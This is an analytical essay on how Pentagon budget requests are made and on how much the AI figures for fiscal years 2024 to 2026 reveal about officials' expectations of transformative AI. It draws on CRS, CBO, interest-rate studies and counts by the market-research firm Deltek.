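# What Pentagon AI budget requests show about expectations of transformative AI

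## How a Pentagon budget request is made

The United States Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, asks Congress for money once a year. "The Pentagon" refers to the department under either name. Each request covers one fiscal year (FY), which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so FY2024 began in October 2023. For FY2024 the Pentagon asked for $842.0 billion in ordinary annual funding, according to *FY2024 Defense Budget Request* (2023) by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which provides Congress with nonpartisan analysis.

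Artificial intelligence is a small part of the request, but outsiders watch that part closely. They usually cite the $1.8 billion requested for AI in each of FY2024 and FY2025 and the $13.4 billion for autonomy in FY2026, and they often infer from these figures how much officials expect AI to change the world. To judge that inference, a reader has to know who chose the amounts, when they chose them and what they gave up to fund them.

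Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability rather than effect, as AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary and an official who uses the term may mean something narrower. Either could arrive without the other. A system might equal people at most desk work but still spread slowly through the economy, and a collection of narrower systems might remake an economy without any of them being AGI.

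Officials can also think highly of AI without expecting it to transform society. They may believe that AI is useful to armed forces, as better radios are, or, more strongly, that it will change warfare. For example, DoD's *Defense Budget Overview* (2023), the summary volume for the FY2024 request, lists new applications of AI among the technologies that can change traditional military conflict and disrupt supply chains. But the same list includes quantum science, biotechnology and space technologies, and the statement is about war and logistics. Believing that AI will transform society goes further. Radar changed air warfare within a few years but did not transform society as the steam engine did. Conversely, a person could expect AI to remake the economy by 2040 and see no reason for the Army to buy more of it next year.

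### Following one dollar

If an Army office wants money for software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, the request has to go through a system called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced the first version of this system in 1961. A cycle typically begins more than two years before the year the money becomes available, according to CRS's *Defense Primer* (2024).

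In the planning phase, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy turns the President's National Security Strategy and the Secretary's National Defense Strategy into guidance for the rest of the department. *Support for the Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform Commission* (Whitley, Bexfield and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with dozens of current and former officials, describes this guidance as a classified document of 50 to 100 pages, mostly text. Many interviewees said it often came late, and some complained that it did not make hard choices, which left the people who assemble the programs to decide priorities.

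Those people work in the programming phase. Each component of the department (the Army, the Navy, a defense agency) writes a five-year plan for its forces, personnel and money, and the head of the component decides until the summer what goes in. Whitley and colleagues heard that the biggest problem is finding an offset, a cut elsewhere to pay for the new thing. A project manager who asks for extra money without offering a cut worries superiors, because the manager apparently ranks the new technology below everything in their own portfolio but above whatever the neighboring managers are doing. The drone software gets its money at this stage by beating other Army projects, and nobody involved needs a view on AI's historical importance to make that choice.

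From summer into the fall, the Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's in-house analysts, reviews the five-year plans, and the Secretary of Defense decides whether to change them. The first year of each plan becomes a budget estimate. The comptroller, the department's chief financial officer, checks whether the pricing is right and whether the office requesting the money could use it within the year. The department normally sends the resulting budget to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, in December. OMB controls it until the President sends the whole federal budget to Congress, usually in February.

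After that, the administration may send an amendment, but otherwise only Congress can change the request. Congress passes an authorization act, which sets policy and recommends funding levels, and appropriations acts, which provide the money. Either kind of act may include more for the software than the Army asked for, less, or nothing. In recent years, Congress has almost always still been working on these acts when the fiscal year began, so the year has started under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that restricts the start of new programs.

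An appropriation creates budget authority, which GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, defines as legal authority to enter into obligations that will lead to outlays (GAO 2005). After OMB releases the money to the comptroller, the Army signs a contract. The amount legally committed at signing is an obligation, and the outlay comes when the Treasury pays the bill. A contract can also have a ceiling, the most the government may pay under it, which can be many times the obligation. One piece of software can therefore have five different dollar amounts: the request, the appropriation, the ceiling, the obligation and the outlay.

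The budget timetable is slow, but leaders can bypass it. Whitley and colleagues describe a February 2018 phone call in which the Secretary of the Army told Lieutenant General Neil Thurgood to start a hypersonic weapons program and field the first battery by FY2023. Thurgood had no funding, no requirements document and no program authorized by Congress. The Army and the comptroller found the first money partly in similar program lines and partly by reprogramming, which means moving funds that Congress has already granted for something else. In another case, the Department of Homeland Security had already sent its FY2011 budget to OMB when a man tried to blow up an airliner on 25 December 2009. In January, just before the February submission, officials added a major purchase of body scanners without offsetting cuts. Interviewees said that the mechanisms for a late change usually exist and that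 winning the leadership's support is the hard part. A request may therefore omit a recent development because it came too late or because no leader thought it urgent, and the figure doesn't show which.

### Where the money appears

Congress assigns money to budget lines, which are single numbered items in the budget. The Pentagon writes justification books to explain to Congress what it would buy with each line. Together, the books run to thousands of pages. Money for drone software might be in a line for an intelligence system whose title does not include "AI".

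Officials disagree about whether AI should have its own budget accounts. Some of the people whom Whitley and colleagues interviewed wanted central accounts, so that money could follow new advances and expertise could gather in one place. Others wanted AI money inside the programs that use it, such as a fighting vehicle that can drive without a crew, large uncrewed ships and the next generation of combat aircraft. They feared that technologists with their own accounts would lose touch with users. When AI is funded inside such programs, no single budget line contains all of it. Someone has to compile a crosscut, which adds up parts of many lines under one theme, and decide how much of a robotic ship counts as AI. A crosscut can therefore grow because the Pentagon wants more AI or because the compiler counted more spending as AI.

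A one-year budget request shows little about what officials expect in later years. The Future Years Defense Program shows more, because it is the Pentagon's plan for the request year and the four years after it. The full version is a classified database, and Congress receives a printed version shortly after the request. If officials expected to need far more of something by the end of the decade, the increase should begin to appear in the later years of the plan. There was no such plan for FY2026. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, lists its absence as one source of uncertainty about future costs in *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026).

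CBO's other source of uncertainty is the kind of funding involved. Most Pentagon funding is discretionary, meaning Congress grants it each year in appropriations acts. Reconciliation funding is mandatory and comes through a separate bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. According to CRS, the FY2026 request combined $848.3 billion in discretionary funding with $113.3 billion that the administration assumed would come through reconciliation, for a total of $961.6 billion.

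The reconciliation law that Congress enacted on 4 July 2025 provided $156.2 billion for defense, and the Pentagon has five years to commit its share, according to CRS's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. Because the FY2026 total includes this multiyear money, it is not directly comparable with earlier annual requests. DoD described its request for this mandatory funding as 88 percent aligned with the House Armed Services Committee, which suggests that legislators had a large influence on what the money was for.

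### When officials prepared each request

The table gives the calendar for the three requests. The preparation dates follow the normal timetable, and actual cycles slip.

| Request | Components write their plans | Secretary and OMB review | Publication | General-purpose AI systems during preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | First half of 2022 | Summer 2022 to early 2023 | March 2023 | GPT-3 (2020) and PaLM (April 2022); ChatGPT only from 30 November 2022 |
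| FY2025 | First half of 2023 | Summer 2023 to early 2024 | March 2024 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 (March 2023), Gemini (December 2023) |
| FY2026 | First half of 2024 | Summer 2024 to January 2025, then revision by a new administration | May and June 2025 | GPT-4o (May 2024), o1 (preview in September 2024); during the revision, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and o3 (April 2025) |

Because of this lag, a small AI figure in the FY2024 request is poor evidence of what officials thought about chatbots. CRS's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* (2022) shows that in June 2022 officials were already programming and budgeting for FY2024 and planning for FY2025. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, the components had long since submitted their plans, the Secretary's program review was over or nearly over, and the Pentagon was weeks from handing the request to OMB. President Biden sent the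 request to Congress on 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4.

The FY2024 request is somewhat better evidence of what officials thought about AI in general, because the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence delivered its final report in March 2021, early enough to inform every stage of that budget cycle. The lag can explain why officials made no large bet on a product that did not yet exist, but not everything they left out.

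The Pentagon claims in its FY2024 overview that the two national strategies of 2022 "fully informed" the request. This is possible for the National Defense Strategy, because the Pentagon sent the finished classified version to Congress on 28 March 2022, while the components were still writing their plans and before the Secretary's program review. The unclassified version came out on 27 October. The claim is weaker for the President's National Security Strategy, which the administration released on 12 October 2022. Whitley and colleagues place that date at the end of the program review for that cycle, and they say the first budget the strategy could fully affect was FY2025.

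FY2025 was the first request for which the components wrote their plans after ChatGPT's release, so it is the earliest in which any resulting change in the Pentagon's views had a full programming season to take effect. But in June 2023 Congress passed the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which limited discretionary defense funding for both FY2024 and FY2025, so new money for AI generally had to come from elsewhere in the defense budget.

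More than one administration shaped the FY2026 request. In December 2023, Whitley and colleagues wrote that a new administration taking office on 20 January 2025 would have two weeks until the FY2026 proposal was due at Congress, and almost no senior appointees in place besides the Secretary. They expected the submission to slip to the spring, but it slipped further. President Trump sent an outline on 2 May, OMB released account-level figures on 30 May, and officials presented the request to reporters on 26 June at DoD's *Off-Camera, On-Background Press Briefing on FY2026 Budget* (2025). OMB's director reportedly said that one reason for the delay was to avoid confusion with the reconciliation bill, which Congress was still debating.

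The components drew up their FY2026 plans under President Biden, in the months around the release of GPT-4o. Trump's appointees revised them after reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had come into use. The reconciliation money was then added on top. Anyone who treats the FY2026 figure as evidence of what "the Pentagon" expected has to specify which group they mean, and the totals alone don't show how much of the money each group chose.

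## Stating in advance what each expectation would predict

Inferring an expectation from a budget figure requires three premises, each of which is only partly true. Officials must have some expectation about AI's future, that expectation must shape what they request, and they must have to give up enough to make a request that it is more than talk.

### From belief to request

Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference. In the version Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, a shopper who can afford either apples or pears and takes the apples shows that she prefers apples, but not what she thinks apples will cost next year. To infer a belief from a choice, an observer also has to know what the person wanted and how useful they thought the purchase would be.

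A hypothetical example shows why a decision to buy computing doesn't reveal how likely an official thinks transformative AI is. Suppose $1 billion could buy either computing or a ship refit, and the refit is worth 1 unit of benefit. One official gives transformative AI a 50 percent chance and thinks the computing would be worth 2 units if it arrives. A second gives it a 10 percent chance but thinks the computing would then be worth 10 units. Both calculate an expected benefit of 1 unit, so both would be willing to buy the computing. A third official is 90 percent sure that transformative AI is coming, but expects companies to build whatever the country needs and so values the government's own computing at 0.5 units. The expected benefit is then 0.45 units, so this official would choose the refit despite being the most confident that transformative AI is coming.

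Many people involved in the budget may have no expectation about transformative AI, and their request can look exactly like one from officials who considered it and dismissed it.

Even officials with strong views start from last year's budget. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in the 1960s that nobody can reconsider a whole government budget every year, so the participants accept most of it and argue about small additions. With Otto Davis and Michael Dempster, he put this into equations. In the simplest one, an agency's request equals its previous appropriation multiplied by a constant, plus a random term. If the constant is 1.05, an agency that received $1.00 billion asks for about $1.05 billion. The formula has no term for beliefs about the future. If it describes AI budget requests well, a request close to last year's appropriation is the default, and only a departure from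 that default is strong evidence of what officials expect.

Critics answered that budgets look steadier when researchers examine larger units. Programs start, double and end inside agencies whose totals barely change, and the formula cannot explain why one agency gets a bigger increase than another. Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky later gave more weight to events that disrupted the pattern. AI programs are small by Pentagon standards, so inertia is a weaker explanation for their budgets than for the department's total. Another $1.8 billion for AI in FY2024 would have equaled about 0.2 percent of the $842.0 billion request.

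The premise about cost comes from the study of signals. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, explains that people cannot credibly convey private information when others know they have a reason to misrepresent it. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applies the idea to governments' intentions on AI, and its *Costly signaling* (2023) describes credible signals as pledges or actions that involve some loss to the sender. A general loses little by wrongly telling a conference that AI will change everything, but one who gives up a squadron to buy computing loses the squadron whether or not the prediction is right.

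A budget request is a stronger commitment than a speech but a weaker one than a fielded squadron. No money is spent until Congress acts, but when the total is fixed, requesting more for AI means requesting less for other programs. This tradeoff was real under the FY2025 spending cap and weaker for the FY2026 reconciliation money. Offices can also make requests strategically. If a program is popular in Congress, its managers may ask for less than they want and wait for legislators to add the rest.

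Rivals also read the budget, so an administration that expected a decisive technology might want to deter China with a large public request, or might want to hide the request. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) warns that signals can be noisy and that governments have to balance transparency against security.

### Whose expectation a request could express

The services mostly compare AI with their other programs, while the Secretary's office can impose a strategy on them. OMB weighs the Pentagon's requests against the rest of the government's and may prefer to fund computing in another department. The President may want a visible initiative or a smaller total budget. Because all of them can change the requested amount, it doesn't reflect a single expectation.

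This process makes omissions less informative than increases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an Army office is convinced it needs a large computing center and proposes one. Army headquarters, the Secretary's office, OMB and the White House each have an 80 percent chance of leaving the proposal intact. The chance that it survives all four reviews is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so more often than not it fails even though each reviewer is likely to approve it. A large item in the final request shows that everyone in the chain at least tolerated it, while its absence may mean that one reviewer objected or that nobody proposed it.

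Leaders can also order their agencies to buy something, as happened with the airport body scanners in January 2010. Such an item is good evidence of what the leader wanted, but not of what people at lower levels expected.

### Four hypotheses

The claim that officials "believe in AI" is too vague to test, because officials can expect different things and respond differently to the same expectation. Four narrower hypotheses cover most of what people mean by it.

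- **Ordinary tool.** Officials expect AI to improve office work, maintenance and analysis, much as earlier software did.
- **Military technology.** Officials expect AI to change how armed forces fight, but do not plan for a transformation of society.
- **Public preparation.** Officials expect transformative AI within about ten years and prepare for it with public money.
- **Left to companies.** Officials have the same expectation, but leave development to private firms and spend little on it themselves.

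People who take transformative AI seriously disagree about whether expecting it leads to a government project. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), forecasts that around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington will become frightened and start asking whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts his main premises, including that a hundredfold increase in spending could be enough for AGI and that AGI would be essential to military competition. But it denies that a state takeover follows, citing electricity, aerospace and the Internet as industries that governments did not absorb in this way. A commenter on the post objected that none of those had a choke point like uranium enrichment, whereas AI has one in its enormous training clusters. Because this debate is unresolved,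 the absence of a government project would not prove that officials do not expect transformative AI.

Predicted spending also depends on timing. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that at some point researchers may understand AGI well enough to have a clear path to it, and a crash program could then greatly shorten the remaining time. If states noticed this, their incentives could shift rather suddenly. Officials who expected transformative AI in ten years might therefore spend modestly for several years and then a great deal. Aschenbrenner's dates fall after the start of FY2025, so a small request for that year would be only weak evidence against his forecast.

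The table lists what each hypothesis predicts for six parts of the budget. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| What to look for | Ordinary tool | Military technology | Public preparation | Left to companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Ordinary cloud capacity | Enough to run models on classified networks and in the field | Very large data centers that the government owns or reserves | Little beyond what running models requires |
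| Model access | Commercial licenses | Models adapted to intelligence, planning and weapons | Guaranteed access to the best models, including unreleased ones | Contracts with several leading companies |
| Security of model weights | Normal computer security | Protection for military models | Protection of the leading models against foreign intelligence services | Help for companies against the same services |
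| Evaluation staff | Software testers | Testers of weapons and military software | Large teams that measure general abilities and dangers | Smaller teams that track what companies have built |
| Growth in later years | Roughly in line with inflation | Steady growth | Steep growth within the five-year plan | Modest growth, perhaps with a reserve |
| Weapons due in the 2040s | No change because of AI | A shift from crewed to uncrewed systems | Cuts or delays that free money for AI | Cuts or delays because the weapons may be obsolete on arrival |

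Computing is the clearest sign of public preparation, because training a leading model takes far more of it than running one. Model access is a weaker sign. A chatbot contract is consistent with every expectation, and officials might sign a large contract for classified work because they want better intelligence analysis or because they think the supplier is about to transform the economy.

The row on model weights helps distinguish officials who would leave transformative AI to companies from those who see AI only as a military technology. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and argues that the stakes are too high to let this continue. This is an advocate's claim, but officials who believed it would have a reason to pay to protect the companies' weights even if they never meant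 to build a model themselves. Officials who wanted only better military software would care mainly about protecting their own copies.

Evaluation staff would cost little. If 200 specialists cost $300,000 each per year, both invented figures, the total would be $60 million a year, less than 0.01 percent of the FY2024 request. Funding them would therefore be weak evidence that the Pentagon was willing to sacrifice other priorities. It could still be evidence of what the Pentagon expects from AI, since few people who regard AI as ordinary software would hire 200 specialists to find out whether it can do a scientist's job.

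Plans for weapons due in the 2040s are evidence of whether officials expect transformative AI, regardless of who they think will build it. Someone who is certain that AI will remake society by 2035 should at least question a submarine that enters service in 2043. But an official who puts the chance at 50 percent still needs submarines in case it doesn't happen, and Congress and the services defend existing programs. Cuts explicitly justified by AI would be strong evidence that officials expect transformative AI, but unchanged plans are only weak evidence that they don't.

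The hypotheses leave some cases out. A government could expect transformative AI but hold back to avoid provoking a rival. Its budget would resemble that of a government that left the work to companies, perhaps with more money for monitoring other countries.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it. All the probabilities in this example are invented to show the method.

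Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that senior officials expect transformative AI within about ten years. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The observer then sees a flat AI budget, and judges that a flat budget had a 0.5 probability if officials hold the expectation and 0.7 if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.7, or 0.71. The new odds are 0.25 × 0.71 = 0.18, or a probability of about 15 percent.

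If the observer instead sees a large computing purchase, which has a probability of 0.4 if officials expect transformative AI and 0.2 if they don't, the ratio is 2. The odds that officials expect it double to 0.5, which raises the probability to about 33 percent. The observer still thinks it more likely that they don't.

The 0.5 and 0.4 are averages, so they don't show the difference between preparing with public money and leaving the work to companies. The next table splits both sides of the comparison into the four hypotheses, using probabilities that give the same averages.

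| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of a flat budget | Chance of a large computing purchase | Probability after a flat budget | Probability after a large purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool | 50% | 0.88 | 0.05 | 67% | 10% |
| Military technology | 30% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 18% | 56% |
| Public preparation | 6.7% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1% | 22% |
| Left to companies | 13.3% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 14% | 11% |

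A flat budget lowers the probability of public preparation from 6.7 percent to 1 percent, and slightly raises the probability that officials expect transformative AI and leave it to companies. A large purchase more than triples the probability of public preparation from 6.7 percent, but the most likely explanation is then that officials see AI as a major military technology.

An observer's conclusion depends as much on their starting estimate as on the budget, so two people can read the same request correctly and still disagree about what officials think. An observer who starts at 5 percent ends at about 4 percent after a flat budget and 10 percent after a large purchase. One who starts at 50 percent ends at 42 percent or 67 percent.

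The answer also depends on how many of the people who expect transformative AI would use public money, which the example assumes is one in three. If all of them would, a flat budget would cut the original 20 percent to about 3 percent, and a large purchase would raise it to 50 percent. If none would, and if leaving the work to companies produced the same budgets as not expecting transformative AI, neither a flat budget nor a large purchase would change the 20 percent.

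If each year's request is mostly the previous year's with a small adjustment, as Wildavsky argued, a second and third flat budget add little evidence to the first. Three flat years in a row should then lower a 20 percent probability to somewhere closer to 15 percent. Multiplying the odds by 0.71 for each year would lower it to about 8 percent, but that treats the years as independent evidence.

### The scale of a national project

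The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program give a sense of what "large" could mean. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a CRS report, compares the two in their peak funding years. Each program's funding was equal to 0.4 percent of GDP, which was 1.0 percent of federal spending for the Manhattan Project and 2.2 percent for Apollo.

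Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calculate that 0.4 percent of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today. Their larger benchmark is $244 billion, or 0.8 percent of GDP, which they give as the share for all of NASA at Apollo's peak. Stine's 0.4 percent covers Apollo alone. The 0.8 percent figure may be a little high, because Stine puts NASA's 1966 funding at one and a half times Apollo's, which would make NASA's share about 0.6 percent.

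The $1.8 billion requested for AI in FY2024 is about 1.5 percent of the $122 billion that a project on the Manhattan scale would take, and the $13.4 billion requested for autonomy in FY2026 is about 11 percent. Such a project would have taken roughly one-seventh of the Pentagon's FY2024 request, too much to hide in the ordinary budget without large cuts elsewhere.

Berg and Ho then estimate how much computation such a project could use to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). They assume that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, that four-fifths of it goes on hardware, and that chips deliver 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. A 100-day run on that hardware would use about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. As a check, they extrapolate Nvidia's sales to American customers and assume one organization has all those chips.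 This gives the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

They settle on roughly 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the training computation of GPT-4. The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. They do not predict that a project will happen. They note that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, and that more money may not shorten the time needed for smaller preparatory runs.

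Part of this estimate relies on computers that companies already own. A government could take control of private data centers, or use the Defense Production Act to move its orders to the front of the queue, without buying all the hardware. The Pentagon's budget might then show far less than the project's real cost.

A huge program doesn't establish that its sponsors expect society to change. Apollo's peak share of GDP was the same as the Manhattan Project's, but its official goals concerned space, science and national prestige rather than a new kind of economy.

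A small early budget doesn't establish the reverse either. Stine reports that officials first estimated the Manhattan Project at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but it eventually cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much. Most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for. Congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check in February 1944.

Energy research is a closer parallel to AI in that private firms were meant to be the main users of the results. President Carter told Americans in 1977 that, apart from preventing war, the energy crisis was the greatest challenge the country would face in their lifetimes. Federal energy research peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP, a quarter of the share spent on the bomb or Apollo. Carter may still have been sincere, since research was one response among many and the government was not the main customer.

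### Inferring the expectation from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, try to infer expectations from a market price in a similar way. They distinguish "aligned" AI, which acts in line with human values and raises world economic growth above 30 percent a year, from "unaligned" AI, which causes human extinction. Expecting either should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be far richer or dead in twenty years, and when fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to pay more.

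The standard formula for the real interest rate, *r*, is the Ramsey rule, *r* = *ρ* + *θg*. In it, *ρ* is how much people prefer having things sooner, *g* is expected growth in consumption, and *θ* is how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. An annual risk of extinction adds to *ρ*. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *θ* at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

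To test the link, Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-protected bonds with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. They also used professional inflation forecasts to calculate real rates for 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates in both datasets. Share prices are a worse guide, because fast growth may raise them while a risk of extinction lowers them.

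When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, which they took to mean that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong. In the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75 percent by March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He thinks this rules out strong confidence in 30 percent growth soon, and says that growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect in rates.

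How much confidence in transformative AI a moderate interest rate rules out depends on how the formula treats uncertainty. With the illustrative values above, if investors were certain that 30 percent growth would begin in twenty years, the 30-year real rate would be about 12 percent. If they gave it a 50 percent chance, the rate would be about 5 percent. At a 10 percent chance, it would be 3.3 percent, barely above the 3.0 percent expected with ordinary growth, because a bond's price depends mostly on the futures in which an extra dollar is still valuable. A moderate rate is therefore compatible with a good deal of worry about transformative AI.

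Economists also disagree about which way AI news moves rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, falling yields mean investors came to expect slower consumption growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi nevertheless conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously, since news about it moves assets with no direct connection to AI.

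Other explanations fit the same falls in yields. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a 2026 post by Hanno Lustig about his research with Howard Kung and James Paron, argues that investors in government debt gain when productivity rises, so good AI news should make them accept lower yields. Yields could also fall if the gains from AI go to wealthy households that save most of what they earn. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an effect that raises interest rates instead. If a household's share of future AI labor depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, households compete to save beforehand, and the model produces much higher interest rates well before that date.

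It is unclear whether expectations about AI explain the recent rise in interest rates. Many estimates of the natural rate, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. But in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found that their four measures of it fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI releases. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. They allow that investors may absorb AI news gradually, through earnings calls and everyday use, which such short windows would miss. A Reuters columnist argued in 2026 that long-term bond markets may at last be adjusting to AI investment.

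A bond yield still has advantages over a budget as a measure of expectations. Anyone who thinks a yield is wrong can trade against it for profit, but an Army analyst who thinks the AI request is too small has no equivalent trade to make. Yields also change every day, while officials fix most of a request many months before it appears. Finally, an investor who expects transformative AI has a reason to act on that belief whether the government or a company builds it, but an official who expects a company to build it may see no reason to request anything.

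A budget has more detail than a bond yield, which combines all expectations about the next thirty years in one number, so economists argue over which of them moved it. Because a budget lists purchases, an observer can check whether an increase went to drones, office software or a data center large enough to train a leading model.

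## Establishing what the $1.8 billion of fiscal 2024 and 2025 counted

The Pentagon requested $874 million for AI in FY2022, about 0.12 percent of its $715 billion total request. It stated no AI total for FY2023. It requested $1.8 billion for FY2024 and, in March 2024, the same amount for FY2025. Each was about 0.21 percent of that year's total request, which was $842.0 billion for FY2024 and $849.8 billion for FY2025.

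These totals are crosscuts, and their compilers may have counted different things in different years. If they counted the same things, the Pentagon doubled its AI request before ChatGPT could have affected it, and stopped increasing it in the first year when ChatGPT could have. That would be an odd pattern for a department that had just become convinced that AI would transform society.

The Pentagon also rounds the AI total to the nearest $100 million, so $1.8 billion could be anything from $1.75 billion to $1.85 billion. The total could therefore have fallen by as much as about 5 percent or risen by nearly 6 percent between fiscal 2024 and 2025, even though both rounded figures are the same.

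### What the Pentagon put in the total

The Department of Defense (DoD) describes the AI money in one sentence of its slides on the FY2024 request. The money is for "responsible AI/ML-enabled capabilities" (ML is machine learning) on secure platforms, and for workforce development and data management across the department. DoD used the same sentence a year later, although it rewrote the neighboring entry on command and control. The sentence mentions neither large computing purchases nor general-purpose models, and DoD did not add either after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

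Some of this money would not count as AI under a narrow definition, because data management includes work that an organization might do to balance its accounts. DoD's FY2025 overview describes Advana (short for "Advancing Analytics"), the Pentagon's main data platform, as a data, analytics and AI platform that began as a tool for financial audits. An Advana upgrade that helps auditors trace payments could be counted in an AI total.

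An outsider cannot tell whether the $1.8 billion includes AI spending from two other parts of the budget. The Pentagon announced the Replicator initiative in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025. Replicator has no budget line of its own, and the services fund its systems through their existing programs. The FY2025 request also has $1.6 billion for testing in a group of technologies that includes hypersonic weapons, lasers, nuclear modernization and "trusted AI", without a separate amount for AI.

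When a reporter asked what the FY2025 figure covered, Pentagon officials could not immediately confirm or list all the programs in it, according to DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024). Mike McCord, then the comptroller, told reporters that AI was in so many places that the number did not necessarily reflect its impact. The trade publication C4ISRNET reports that he promised an accurate inventory as soon as possible.

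The missing list makes the doubling since FY2022 hard to interpret. In 2022 the Pentagon merged its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center with offices for data and digital services to create the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for AI adoption across the department. If the compilers of the FY2024 total counted the merged office's data work as AI, part of the increase from $874 million came from relabeling. The increase may also have been real, since the department had been trying to adopt AI for years. Only a program-by-program comparison of the two totals could show how much came from relabeling.

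The list matters less when comparing FY2024 with FY2025. The description did not change and the same administration compiled both totals, so what they counted is less likely to have changed much. The flat figure is therefore better evidence about whether the AI request grew between those two years than about how much the Pentagon spent on AI.

### Two other counts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted more than 685 AI-related projects at the Pentagon, several of them tied to major weapons systems, according to C4ISRNET. Split equally among 685 projects, $1.8 billion would be about $2.6 million each. That could pay for a small software team but would cover little of the cost of a major weapons program. Either most of the projects are very small or much of their funding is outside the $1.8 billion.

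A project count cannot show which, because a trial of a filing tool and an aircraft's targeting software each count as one project. McCord's promise also suggests that in March 2024 the Pentagon did not yet have a complete inventory with a dollar amount for each project.

Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024) counted $20.9 billion in AI-related programs in the FY2025 request, almost twelve times the Pentagon's $1.8 billion. Deltek is a market-research vendor whose customers include contractors looking for government work.

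Deltek's analysts search the research and procurement requests for keywords associated with a technology. When a program matches, they count its whole budget, because the published data don't let them separate the AI part. Suppose a missile program has a budget of $400 million, of which $8 million pays for software that recognizes targets. The analysts would add $400 million to the AI total, fifty times what the program spends on AI. If finishing the rocket motor cuts the program's budget by $60 million, the AI total falls by $60 million even though the software's budget hasn't been cut.

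Deltek's total is too large to be a plausible measure of AI spending. About $19.8 billion of it is in the research, development and testing account, for which the Pentagon requested $143.2 billion. If all of that $19.8 billion were for AI, AI would make up about a seventh of the request. Deltek warns that its sums are not the full AI budget of any part of the department and that AI may be a small part of a program it counts. A wide search makes sense for contractors, who want to avoid missing relevant programs even if they have to check some irrelevant ones.

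Keyword searches can also miss AI spending, because a program's documents may use a different term or leave the AI work out of a short public description. Deltek's total is almost entirely research and procurement money, so it would exclude much of the staff and services that the Pentagon pays for from its operating accounts. Actual AI spending could therefore be higher than $20.9 billion. It could also be lower than $1.8 billion, because that figure includes general data management.

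Deltek's total for FY2025 was $25 million, or about 0.1 percent, higher than for FY2024. This gives limited support to the Pentagon's flat figure. Another $1.8 billion of AI spending would have raised Deltek's total by almost 9 percent, but cuts to a few missile or aircraft programs could have offset the increase. Deltek found that the number of AI-related programs had increased, and that large drops in a few programs, including an Army missile-defense program and an Air Force program for aerospace vehicles, accounted for the falling totals since FY2023.

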